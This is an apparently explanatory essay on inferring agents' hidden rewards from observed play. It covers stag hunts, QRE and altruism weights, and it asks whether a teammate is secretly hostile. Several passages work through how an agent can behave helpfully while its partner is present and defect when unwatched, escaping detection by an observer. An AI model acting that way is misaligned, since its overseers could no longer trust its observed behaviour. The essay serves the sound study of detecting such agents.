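The formula covers joint actions in which everyone except agent i follows the equilibrium. When another agent departs from the equilibrium, agent i's reward can take any value, because none of the inequalities involves that reward. The lemma as printed extends the formula to these joint actions, with no penalty term. In the 2×2 game, that would force the teammate's reward at (a2,b1) and (a2,b2) to equal its reward at (a1,b1), and T would no longer be feasible. Elsewhere in the paper, Freihaut and Ramponi treat these rewards as unrestricted, as their definition implies.

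The inequalities therefore leave most of the reward table unconstrained, and the unconstrained share grows with the number of agents. In a team of four agents with five actions each, the inequalities involve only 5 of the teammate's 625 rewards in each state.

### One hunt, three games

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with the stag hunt, a standard game in which two hunters each choose stag or hare, and it takes both of them to catch a stag. An observer sees both hunters choose stag. The table shows the original game's payoffs from their earlier version, followed by two other sets of payoffs that fit the same observation. Player 1's choice and payoff are listed first.

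| Choices | Original game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag, stag** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Stag, hare** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **Hare, stag** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| **Hare, hare** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the original game, each hunter wants to do whatever the other does, so there are two pure equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. In the first alternative, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so the hare equilibrium disappears.

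The second alternative is a different kind of game, in which either hunter can switch from stag to hare and still get 2, while the other drops from 2 to −1. The abandoned hunter can't usefully retaliate, because switching to hare as well would bring it −10. This gives two new equilibria, each with one hunter exploiting the other. Yet the two players' payoffs have a correlation of about 0.91, because both badly want to avoid the last row, where both hunt hare, and an observer who relied on this correlation would conclude that the hunters were close allies.

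The second alternative fits the observation only because a hunter whose partner chooses stag gets 2 from either stag or hare. An observer could exclude it by replacing the weak inequality with a strict one, which requires the observed choice to be better than the other. This wouldn't exclude the first alternative, in which stag is worth two points more than hare.

Freihaut and Ramponi credit Fu and colleagues with first noting the limits of observing a single equilibrium, and they prove that acting on the wrong feasible reward can cause large losses. In their construction, two players, neither of them hostile, each choose one of two actions and then stay permanently in the resulting state. Each player receives a reward of 1 per step if their choices match and nothing otherwise. The observer sees both choose the first action. One feasible reward explains this behaviour perfectly but also makes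 both kinds of mismatch equilibria, so an algorithm that trains new players on it may teach them to mismatch. In the true game, one of them could then gain at least 1/(1−γ) by switching, which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If the algorithm picks at random among the three pure equilibria of the recovered game, the expected loss is at least two thirds of that.

As a remedy, Freihaut and Ramponi propose requiring the reward to explain every equilibrium of the original game instead of one. This works in the stag hunt because neither alternative makes it an equilibrium for both players to hunt hare. They acknowledge that finding even one equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, and an observer of a real team rarely sees any equilibrium other than the one the team plays. The remedy also doesn't help when a game has only one equilibrium, as the 2×2 team game does when both players have reward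 T.

### A teammate that helps while the partner is there

Suppose the partner always plays a1 and the teammate always plays b1. A teammate with reward T = (3, 2; 1, 0) would do this, and so would one with reward

$$r_2=(3,\,2;\;0,\,10).$$

The two rewards are identical in the a1 row, so further play against a1 cannot distinguish them. Watching for occasional mistakes won't help either, because b1 is better by one point under both. But if the partner switches to a2, the teammate with reward r₂ picks b2 and the team gets 0 instead of 1.

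The correlation between r₂ and T is −0.56 with equal weights. Removing the partner-only terms makes it −0.63, so the disagreement isn't one of the distortions an observer could correct for. On the test by consequences, the teammate scores a perfect 1 against a partner who plays a1 and 0 against one who plays a2. Unlike in the second stag-hunt table, this result isn't caused by a tie.

A simple example shows how such a reward could arise. Suppose the partner can guard the team's supplies (a1) or go scouting (a2), while the teammate can carry loads (b1) or stay beside the supplies (b2). When the partner is on guard, the teammate gains nothing by staying and does slightly better by carrying. When the partner is scouting, the teammate can stay and steal the supplies. Many kinds of disloyalty have this structure because they are possible only when others are absent or busy.

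Whether the partner can expose the teammate by leaving now and then depends on whether the teammate knows in time. If the teammate has to choose before learning what the partner will do, and the partner plays a1 with probability p, then b1 is worth 3p to the teammate and b2 is worth 2p + 10(1−p). The teammate prefers b1 as long as p is above 10/11, or about 91%. A partner who leaves unpredictably 5% of the time would therefore see a perfectly helpful teammate. A partner who leaves half the time would expose this reward, but not (3, 2; 0, 0.5), under which b2 is worth only half a point more than b1 when the partner is away, and b1 is worth one point more than b2 when the partner is present. A teammate with this second reward would still steal if it knew for certain that the partner was away.

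The same gap can make a harmless teammate look bad. If the record shows only b2 against a1, the teammate might still help every partner who played a2. For example, a reward of (0, 1; 10, 0) explains the record, and a teammate with this reward plays b1 as soon as the partner switches to a2.

### The limit on exact opposition

There is one hostile reward that can't hide so easily, namely −T itself. Hold the partners' policies fixed and write J_T(π) for the team's expected return when the teammate follows policy π. Suppose a single policy π* is optimal both for a teammate that wants to maximise T and for one that wants to minimise it. Then, for every other policy π,

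$$J_T(\pi^*)\ge J_T(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -J_T(\pi^*)\ge -J_T(\pi).$$

The second inequality is the same as J_T(π*) ≤ J_T(π), so the two returns must be equal. Since π was arbitrary, every policy gives the team the same return. A reward exactly opposed to the team's can therefore explain a rational teammate's team-optimal behaviour only if the teammate's choices don't affect the team's return.

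If nobody approaches a camp at night, the team is equally safe whether its lookout is awake or asleep, so the lookout's behaviour that night isn't evidence of whose side the lookout is on. In the 2×2 game, by contrast, b1 always gives the team one point more than b2, so a rational teammate that plays b1 can't have the hostile reward −T or any positive multiple of it, with or without shaping. The utilitarian cooperative strategy of Lin and colleagues does allow −T here, but only because it lets a player sacrifice its own reward to increase the total.

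The argument also holds when the teammate is only nearly optimal. If the return of π* is within ε of the best possible under both T and −T, the highest and lowest team returns that the teammate could have caused differ by at most 2ε. In the 2×2 game they differ by 1, so the teammate's return must be at least 0.5 below the best possible under at least one of T and −T.

However, the result applies to a whole policy, including what the teammate would do in future rounds, and a record usually covers only the beginning. Suppose that playing b1 in the first round wins the partner's trust, and that a trusted teammate can make the team lose 5 points in the second round. With γ = 0.9, a teammate with reward −T loses one point by helping first and then gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it plays b1 in the first round, as a loyal teammate would. The two policies differ, as the result requires, but an observer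 who sees only the first round can't tell them apart.

Ruling out −T still leaves many other hostile rewards. The reward (3, 2; 0, 10) fits the observed behaviour because it agrees with T wherever the teammate has already had to choose, and opposes T only where the partner plays a2. So when a teammate has behaved well, it helps to ask which choices that matter to the team it has never had to make. A long record is much less reassuring if it covers only the same few situations.

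### Hostile or mistaken?

All of this assumes that the teammate chooses well for its own reward. Without that assumption, even −T is possible again. A teammate that plays b2 in every round may be a capable saboteur, or it may be a loyal partner whose controls have swapped labels, so that it presses b2 believing it to be b1. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that favouring simpler explanations is not enough to separate motive from competence.

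Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by its reward function R and its *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and tries to infer the pair (p, R) from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, to show that the difficulty isn't a shortage of data.

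"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first shows that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward R and policy π, a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π explains the behaviour when paired with R. Together with an earlier result on corrupted reward signals, this implies that whatever policy an assistant follows in trying to serve the agent's reward, its regret under some compatible reward is at least half of the worst possible regret.

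An observer could try to rule out these seemingly absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, an approach that makes inference possible despite many similar impossibility results. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach by measuring a pair's simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

Their argument against the reply starts from the fact that running a compatible pair's planner on its reward reproduces the policy, π. That takes only a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also turn the policy into any of three degenerate pairs. The first combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero. The second combines a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and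 0 for anything else. The third combines an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward. All three are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

For a teammate that always plays b1, the greedy pair has the reward (1, 0; 1, 0), and the anti-greedy pair has (−1, 0; −1, 0). After the observer removes the partner-only terms, the first reward has a correlation of 1 with T, the second has −1, and the zero reward has no correlation with T. An observer who looks for the simplest explanation therefore gets three almost equally good answers, in which the teammate is a perfect ally, a perfect enemy or indifferent.

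The same construction applies to a sensible explanation (p, R), in which a planner p turns a reward function R into the behaviour p(R). The negative of the planner, −p, is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so (−p, −R) explains the same behaviour. Describing this second explanation takes only two extra sign changes, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its opposite.

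Program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could encode the true pair as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those in which operations like changing a sign or finding a maximum are short to write. This restriction seems fair, since choosing a language because it gives the right answer would build that answer into the prior.

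They also conjecture, with weaker support, that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a simplicity prior would favour the wrong answer. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite a study in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, which suggests that judgements of rationality involve choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

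Later critics have suggested that the same argument would also rule out finding laws in physics. Physicists split what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and degenerate splits exist there as well. For example, one could shrink the laws to almost nothing and put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions. Physicists still find laws, so these critics question whether degenerate splits should stop an observer from finding rewards.

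One answer is that simplicity may be a good guide to predicting behaviour without showing how to divide the prediction into a planner and a reward. A human brain may contain nothing that corresponds to a single reward function, in which case the simplest way to predict a person won't involve one. This defence of the result is reasonable for people but less convincing for a teammate that does have both parts, such as a game-playing program that searches ahead using a stored score. Such a program has a correct split, which an engineer could find by reading its code, but someone who sees only its moves still couldn't identify it.

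The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) lead to the same behaviour in every game, so an observer who only wants to predict the teammate can use either one. The difference matters when somebody tries to change the teammate. Correcting the labels on the controls makes the loyal but confused partner helpful. It doesn't change the behaviour of a saboteur that was already pressing the button it intended to press, and training that improves the saboteur's planning will make it more dangerous.

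Ordinary mistakes also affect far fewer situations than a negated planner does. An agent described by −p chooses the worst action according to its own reward in every game, while a partner misled by swapped labels goes wrong only at those controls. Moving both agents to correctly labelled controls would distinguish them, provided the observer can assume that the partner's confusion doesn't persist there. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann take people's frequent agreement about one another's motives as a sign that people share such assumptions. They also think it is promising to start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to an agent with systematic biases.

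The usual normative assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, under which mistakes are random and those that lose a lot of reward are rare. This assumption works badly for a partner that repeats the same mistake. Suppose the partner with swapped labels plays b2 ten times in a row, and the observer assumes softmax choice with β = 1. A single b2 favours −T by a factor of about 2.7, so ten favour it by about 22,000 to 1, and the observer would be almost certain of the wrong reward.

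Adding "reward T with swapped labels" as a third hypothesis removes the observer's false certainty, but the observer still can't distinguish this hypothesis from −T. Both predict b2 equally often, so their relative odds stay at their prior value however long the record gets. To change those odds, the observer needs separate evidence of the teammate's competence. For example, it could watch the teammate use the same controls alone in a task where the teammate's goal is safe to assume.

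## What can be pinned down if agents choose imperfectly?

A teammate that always takes its best action reveals which action it prefers, but not by how much. Occasional mistakes reveal the strength of the preference if mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) includes this assumption because each agent chooses by a softmax rule with inverse temperature β.

Suppose the partner in the 2×2 game plays a1 with probability p, and write r̄₂(b) for the teammate's reward from action b, averaged over the partner's choices. The teammate's probability of playing b is then proportional to exp(β r̄₂(b)). Dividing the probability of b1 by that of b2 cancels the constant of proportionality, and taking logarithms gives

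$$\log\frac{\pi_2(b1)}{\pi_2(b2)}=\beta\,\big[\bar r_2(b1)-\bar r_2(b2)\big].$$

At β = 1, a teammate that plays b1 73% of the time prefers it by log(0.73/0.27), or about one point. If it plays b1 52.5% of the time, it prefers b1 by a tenth of a point.

The inferred size of the preference depends on the softmax assumption as well as the data. A teammate that chose at random in 54% of rounds and otherwise took its favourite action would also play b1 73% of the time, however small its preference. An observer who assumed softmax would still identify the preferred action but could badly misjudge how strongly the teammate prefers it.

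The observer also needs to know β, because the equation contains only its product with the reward. At β = 2, playing b1 73% of the time would indicate a preference of half a point. The size of β matters less if the observer only wants the reward's correlation with the team objective T, since multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation. The sign matters more, because a softmax agent with a negative β favours its worst actions, like Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planner. The observer therefore relies on the assumption that β is positive to tell T from −T.

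In a game with many states, Freihaut and Ramponi derive the corresponding result for the average reward. In the notation used here, it is

$$\bar R_i(s,a_i)=\frac1\beta\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+V_i(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big],$$

where the expectation averages over the partner's actions and the next state. As in the formula for a pure Nash equilibrium, V_i can be any function, so the last two terms are only shaping. The first term, (1/β) log π_i, is therefore the teammate's average reward up to shaping. An observer who knows the game's transition probabilities can use it in place of the true reward in any comparison that ignores shaping, such as the adjusted correlation with the partner's policy held fixed. So if the QRE assumption is right, the observer can determine how well the teammate's preferences agree with T while it plays with its current partner.

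### One average, many rewards

Let x be the teammate's gain from choosing b1 over b2 when the partner plays a1, and y the gain when the partner plays a2. The log-ratio determines only the average px + (1−p)y, where p is the probability that the partner plays a1, so it may not show what the teammate would do when the partner takes a particular action.

The teammate with reward (3, 2; 0, 10) steals when its partner goes scouting, and has x = 1 and y = −10. If the partner leaves unpredictably 5% of the time and β = 1, the average gain is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and the teammate plays b1 only 61% of the time, compared with 73% under T. An observer could get some warning from this difference, which would not appear if the teammate played perfectly.

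However, the warning has innocent explanations. A teammate that gains 0.45 from b1 in both rows would behave in exactly the same way, and so would a teammate with reward T and β = 0.45. The observer can't tell these explanations apart by recording more rounds of the same play.

Even if the observer knew that x = 1, y would be hard to estimate. Since y = (0.45 − 0.95x)/0.05, an error of 0.1 in the estimated average becomes an error of 2 in y. Freihaut and Ramponi find the same problem in general. Their formula for the reward of one joint action divides by the partner's probability of playing its part, and their error bound divides by both the true and the estimated probability, which multiplies the bound by 400 when both are 5%. So if the partner is rarely away, the teammate's rewards for what it does during those absences are the least certain, which is a problem if that is when it would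 misbehave.

### Counting the equations

The February 2025 version of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns to explain why individual rewards remain undetermined. The conclusion is correct, but the paper incorrectly counts 2|S||A| − 2 independent equations and (|S||A||B|)² unknown rewards, where |S| is the number of states and |A| and |B| are the two players' numbers of actions.

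The correct count is straightforward. In each state, the first player's |A| probabilities add up to one, so they provide |A| − 1 independent log-ratios. The second player provides |B| − 1. Each player's reward has one entry per state and joint action, so altogether there are

$$|S|\,(|A|+|B|-2)\ \text{equations for}\ 2\,|S|\,|A|\,|B|\ \text{unknowns}.$$

For two states and five actions per player, this gives 16 equations and 100 unknowns. The paper's formulas give 18 equations and 2,500 unknowns, because they count the two probability constraints once for the whole game instead of once per state, and they square the number of rewards without a reason to.

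Assuming that the players' rewards are identical or exactly opposite halves the number of unknowns, but they still outnumber the equations by (|A|−1)(|B|−1) + 1 in each state, which is always at least one.

If each agent has five actions, the teammate's reward in a single state has 25 entries. Five of its dimensions are terms that depend only on the partner's action, so they don't affect the teammate's choice. The other 20 could affect it, but the log-ratios provide only four equations. The remaining 16 dimensions determine how the teammate would respond if the partner changed its policy.

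### The stag hunt with mistakes

Freihaut and Ramponi return to the stag hunt to show that QRE rules out rewards that Nash equilibrium allows. Each hunter receives a payoff of A when both hunt stag, B for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, C for hunting stag while the other hunts hare, and D when both hunt hare. The true values are A = 3, B = C = 0 and D = 1.

The first hunter chooses stag with probability 0.78 and the second with probability 0.89. These probabilities fit inverse temperatures of 0.5 and 1. (The paper calls the two numbers regularisation parameters and divides by them in its policy formula, but its example works only if one multiplies by them.) The log-ratios then give each hunter's average gain from choosing stag over hare:

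$$\begin{aligned}
\text{first hunter:}\quad 0.89\,(A-B)+0.11\,(C-D)&=2.58,\\
\text{second hunter:}\quad 0.78\,(A-B)+0.22\,(C-D)&=2.14.
\end{aligned}$$

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives A − B ≈ 3.02, and substituting this back gives C − D ≈ −0.98. These are close to the true differences, 3 and −1. The paper prints B − A = 3, which has the wrong sign and would mean that a hunter gains by abandoning a partner who hunts stag.

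The correct solution excludes both alternative games that fitted the Nash observation. D − C is −1 in the first game, and B − A is zero in the second, where either hunter can abandon the other without losing anything. This seems to help an observer who wants to rule out exploitation.

But the two equations have a single solution only because the observer assumed that both hunters share one payoff table. If their payoffs may differ, each hunter has two unknown payoff differences and only one equation. The game in the next table, which lists the first hunter's choice and payoff first, fits the observed probabilities just as well.

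| Choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| **Stag, stag** | 2, 2 |
| **Stag, hare** | −1, 2 |
| **Hare, stag** | 2, −1 |
| **Hare, hare** | −24.5, −10.7 |

The first hunter gains nothing by hunting stag rather than hare if the other hunts stag, and gains 23.5 if the other hunts hare. The average gain is 0.11 × 23.5, or about 2.58, as required. The second hunter's average gain is 0.22 × 9.7, or about 2.14. This is the exploitative game again with slightly different payoffs, because either hunter can switch to hare without losing anything when the other hunts stag, leaving the other with −1.

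It is sensible to assume that two similar hunters have the same payoff table. The assumption is strong when the observer suspects one of them, because it means the suspect values its own outcomes the same way the other hunter does. Even with a shared table, the observer can't determine A − C, the amount a stag hunter gains when its partner also hunts stag.

### What further structure buys

An observer can avoid the averaging problem by assuming that the reward is *separable*, meaning that it is the sum of a term for each player's action. The teammate's gain from b1 over b2 is then the same whatever the partner does. T has this form, since it gives two points for a1 and one for b1, but the reward (3, 2; 0, 10) doesn't. This assumption rules out a teammate that helps only while its partner is present.

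Separability does not determine how the teammate's reward depends on its partner's actions, so Freihaut and Ramponi also assume that the game is zero-sum. The partner's choices then reveal this dependence, because whatever the partner gains, the teammate loses. Together, the two assumptions determine the reward in each state up to an additive constant, provided the observer knows the values of future states, which also enter the equation.

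The 2×2 game shows how much this result depends on the assumption. Suppose both players have reward T and β = 1. The partner then plays a1 about 88% of the time and the teammate plays b1 about 73% of the time, which gives log-ratios of 2 and 1. An observer who assumes a separable, shared reward recovers T, up to a constant. An observer who assumes separable, opposite rewards concludes that the teammate loses two points when the partner plays a1 and gains one when it plays b1 itself, so its reward is (−1, −2; 1, 0). This is the row-swapped reward minus two points in every entry, and its correlation with T is −0.6.

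Each observer has a unique answer that fits the record perfectly, and the two answers differ only in the partner-only term. As with Nash play, the opposition that the second observer was trying to detect came from the zero-sum assumption.

An observer who knows the partner's reward is T can test the assumption, because a teammate with reward −T would play b2 rather than b1 about 73% of the time.

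A more flexible approach is to describe the reward with a limited number of features. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, do this for zero-sum games. They write the payoff as

$$Q(a,b)=\phi(a,b)^{\top}\theta,$$

where φ lists d known features of the joint action and θ contains their unknown weights. If the players have m and n actions, their log-ratios provide m + n − 2 linear equations for θ. The equations have a unique solution exactly when their coefficient matrix has rank d, which means that d of the equations are independent. The number of features can therefore be at most m + n − 2.

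In the 2×2 game, the method can identify at most two reward weights. The features "the partner plays a1" and "the teammate plays b1" meet the rank condition, because each player's log-ratio determines one weight. If the observer adds a feature to represent theft, in which the teammate stays with the supplies while the partner is away, there are three weights and only two equations. The method would identify the reward only if the observer left that feature out.

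### How many observations are enough?

The method in "Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games" first estimates both players' policies, for example by counting how often each action occurs. It then chooses the θ that comes closest to satisfying all the log-ratio equations, measured by the sum of squared errors. When the rank condition holds, Liao and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error in the whole payoff table is at most of order

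$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

after N observed rounds. Four times as many observations therefore halve the bound on the error.

When the rank condition fails, the method returns a *confidence set*, a collection of weight vectors that contains every feasible one with high probability. As the record grows, this set approaches the feasible set at a rate of 1/√N. It doesn't shrink to a single weight vector, because the feasible set contains many. Liao and colleagues also discuss choosing the smallest weight vector in the confidence set, which again adds the analyst's own preference.

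How often agents make mistakes strongly affects how much data an observer needs. Suppose the teammate prefers b1 by one point and the observer knows β. The usual large-sample formula for the standard error of a log-ratio then gives the following figures.

| Inverse temperature β | How often the teammate plays b2 | Rounds needed for a standard error of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 47.5% | about 40,100 |
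| **1** | 26.9% | about 510 |
| **2** | 11.9% | about 240 |
| **5** | 0.7% | about 600 |

At β = 0.1 the teammate chooses almost at random, so its preference is hard to detect. At β = 10 it plays b2 only about once in 22,000 rounds, so a shorter record would probably contain no mistakes from which to estimate the size of the preference. The preference is easiest to measure when the teammate errs moderately often.

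Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee for Markov games reflects the difficulty of rare actions. They assume that every action has a probability of at least Δ_min and that the observer can sample any state and joint action at will. The number of samples that suffices is then of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S||A||B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error and R_max the largest possible reward. The last factor is about 188 when the rarest action has a probability of 0.27 and 160,000 when it has a probability of 0.05. This is an upper bound, so a good method might need much less data. The product |A||B| also means that the bound grows exponentially with the number of players.

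*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an observer can learn without the softmax assumption in one-round games with n actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. The observer tries to estimate the set of all payoff tables under which the players' policies form a Nash equilibrium.

With exact equilibrium play, no fixed number of observations is enough to determine the feasible rewards in every case. If the teammate never plays b2, its average reward from b1 must be at least as high as from b2. But if it deliberately plays b2 with any positive probability, however small, the two rewards must be equal. A finite record may not distinguish a probability of zero from one in a billion, although the corresponding sets of feasible rewards are far apart. Under QRE, playing b2 very rarely indicates a strong preference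 for b1, whereas under exact equilibrium it implies indifference.

Barbara and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every action a player uses has a probability of at least π_min. The number of observations needed to estimate the feasible set within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is then of order

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\!\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

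up to logarithmic factors. The first term covers finding out which actions the players use, and the second covers estimating how often they use them. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

They also allow approximate equilibria, in which each player could gain up to α by switching. For small ε, the required number of observations is of order

$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\alpha}.$$

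The tolerance α removes the sudden jump at zero, but halving it doubles the data needed. The rates are the same for zero-sum and general-sum games, so assuming that a game is zero-sum doesn't make the feasible set quicker to estimate in the worst case.

This approach gives the observer a weaker result than the log-ratio does. A teammate with reward T that plays b2 27% of the time loses 0.27 points per round on average, so α has to be at least 0.27. An observer who knows only that α = 0.27 can conclude that b1 is somewhere between 1 point better and 0.37 points worse than b2, which leaves open which action the teammate prefers. The softmax rule excludes the possibility that b1 is worse, because it assumes that the teammate plays its better action more often, and it narrows the remaining range to a single number.

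These rates describe how accurately the observer can locate the feasible set, so they don't remove the ambiguity within it. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, even unlimited observations of responses to one fixed partner policy are not enough to choose a good strategy against the other player. One remedy is to vary the partner's policy. Villin and Dimitrakakis place agents in varied groups for a similar reason.

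### Is the equilibrium unique?

Freihaut and Ramponi also favour QRE because they believe it solves the problem of multiple equilibria. They write in the abstract of their published version that entropy-regularised games, which give players a bonus for randomness, have a unique equilibrium. This is true of the zero-sum games that Liao and colleagues study. In those games, one player maximises an objective that the other minimises, and the bonuses curve the objective so that there is only one equilibrium.

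Bergerault and colleagues note that, with the bonus, a player has a unique best response to any given partner policy. But a game may still have several pairs of policies in which each policy is the best response to the other.

The original stag hunt provides a counterexample. A hunter whose partner hunts stag with probability x expects 3x from stag and 1 − x from hare, so stag is better by 4x − 1. If both hunters have the same β, an equilibrium must satisfy

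$$x=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta(4x-1)\big)}.$$

At β = 4 this equation has three solutions, with x approximately 0.028, 0.133 and 0.99999. In the first equilibrium, each hunter usually chooses hare because the other usually does. In the last, both almost always choose stag. Below β ≈ 3.6 there is only one equilibrium, so regularisation guarantees uniqueness in this game only if the hunters make enough mistakes.

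The log-ratio equations hold at each equilibrium separately, even when there are several. At x = 0.028, the logarithm of the ratio of stag to hare is about −3.56. Dividing by β = 4 gives −0.89, the value of 4x − 1. At the stag equilibrium, the same calculation gives 3. The observer needs to know which policies the hunters used, but not why they settled on them. If the observer saw both equilibria, the two results would determine B − A and D − C separately for each hunter, even without a shared table.

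Combining records from different equilibria does cause errors. Suppose half of a record comes from pairs at the hare equilibrium and half from pairs at the stag equilibrium. Overall, hunters choose stag about 51% of the time, and the preference for stag estimated from the log-ratio is only 0.014 points. Against a partner who chose stag 51% of the time, stag would be better by 1.06 points. An observer with data from several teams should therefore check whether the teams have settled into different habits before combining their records.

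Assuming a unique equilibrium is also risky for methods that test a candidate reward by computing an equilibrium and comparing it with recorded behavior. If the method computes the stag equilibrium but the hunters play the hare equilibrium, it may reject the correct reward. At the hare equilibrium, each hunter earns about 0.95 instead of nearly 3, although each would gain from hunting stag if the other reliably did so. An observer who expected the hunters to cooperate because both prefer stag could easily mistake this coordination failure for hostility.

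## Can hostility be inferred as a negative weight on other agents' rewards?

A general reward table has far more entries than a record of play can determine. Psychologists and economists often describe social motives with one number, the weight a person puts on other people's outcomes. As Villin and Dimitrakakis summarise it, Jack Sawyer's altruism scale (1966) measures this weight relative to the person's concern for their own outcome. A positive weight means the person benefits when others do well, zero means pure self-interest, and a negative weight means the person benefits when others do badly. If a teammate's reward has this form, an observer could look for hostility by estimating the sign of this weight.

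### Measuring the weight in people

The weight that people put on their own and others' outcomes is called *social value orientation*. UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* describes a questionnaire that distinguishes four orientations. Let λ be the weight a person puts on the other's outcome relative to their own. A cooperative person maximises the joint outcome (λ = 1), an individualistic person maximises their own outcome (λ = 0), and a competitive person maximises their own outcome minus the other's (λ = −1). An altruistic person maximises only the other's outcome, which is the limit as λ becomes very large.

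Another common questionnaire asks people to choose among three ways of dividing points. In one example, the prosocial option gives 480 points to each person, the individualistic option gives 540 to the chooser and 280 to the other, and the competitive option gives 480 to the chooser and 80 to the other. Someone who maximises their own points plus λ times the other's takes the prosocial option if λ is above 0.3, the competitive option if λ is below −0.3, and the individualistic option in between. A person with λ = −0.25 therefore answers this question the same way as a purely self-interested person.

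*Wherefore Art Thou Competitors* compares this questionnaire with another, the Slider Measure, in 8,021 people from 31 countries and regions. The three-option questionnaire classified 13.7% of those it could classify as competitors, while the Slider Measure classified only 2.7% of everyone that way, partly because only two of its six items separate competition from self-interest. One of the other items ranges from 50 points for the chooser and 100 for the other person to 85 for the chooser and 15 for the other person. Anyone with λ below about 0.41 prefers the second division, so λ = 0 and λ = −1 lead to the same answer.

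This slider also has a middle position that gives 63 points to the chooser and 68 to the other person. People who dislike inequality may prefer it, but a fixed λ can't explain this. For each point the chooser gains along the slider, the other person loses one, so someone with a fixed λ either prefers one end or is indifferent between all positions.

Competition is still worth distinguishing from self-interest. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors* found that prosocial and individualistic people cooperate with a partner who copies their last move, but competitive people tend not to. A self-interested teammate may therefore cooperate once it benefits from doing so, while a spiteful one may not.

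### Inferring help and hindrance from movement

Questionnaires let the researcher choose the options, but an observer of a team usually has to work with whatever choices arose. In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, modelled how people infer social goals from watching two agents move around a maze. A small agent wants to reach either a flower or a tree. A large agent, which can push the small one and move boulders, may want to reach one of these objects too, or it may want to help or hinder the small agent. If it has a social goal, its reward is

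$$R_{\text{large}}=\rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{small}}\big]-\text{cost of its own action},$$

where ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. The model computes how an agent with each goal would behave, allowing for softmax mistakes, and then uses Bayes' rule to work out which goal best explains the movements.

Twenty adults judged the large agent's goal at four points in each of 24 scenarios. Their judgements correlated with the inverse planning model's at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. For a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.66. After the complete videos, the inverse planning model's most likely goal matched people's in 23 of the 24 scenarios. The cue model also generalised poorly. When it was fitted to scenarios without a moving boulder, its correlation with people's judgements was only 0.42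 in scenarios that had one.

In one scenario, the large agent passes over both the flower and the tree, so at first it could be looking for either. It then steps off an object and blocks the small agent's path. Both the people and the model treated this as strong evidence of hindering, because an agent that wanted the object would have stayed on it.

Agreement with people doesn't establish that the inferred motives are correct, though, since people and the model could make the same mistake. Each large agent also had either an object goal or a social goal, never a mixture of the two. An observer of a real team has to consider teammates that pursue their own interests while also caring about their partners', positively or negatively. (A follow-up by Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, combined a Bayesian model with experiments on how 10-month-old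 infants evaluate helpful and unhelpful actions.)

### The altruism model in a Markov game

Villin and Dimitrakakis allow such mixtures. Each agent i has an *intrinsic reward* r_i, which describes its own interests, and an altruism level λ_i. When it plays in a group g of n agents, it maximises

$$R_{g,i}(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\in g,\;k\ne i}r_k(s,a_k).$$

The second term is λ_i times the average intrinsic reward of the other agents. At λ = 1, an agent values this average as much as its own intrinsic reward. At λ = 0 it ignores the others, and at λ = −1 it values their average loss as much as its own gain. If everyone has λ = −1, the rewards sum to zero and the game is pure conflict. If everyone has λ = n − 1, all n agents have the same reward.

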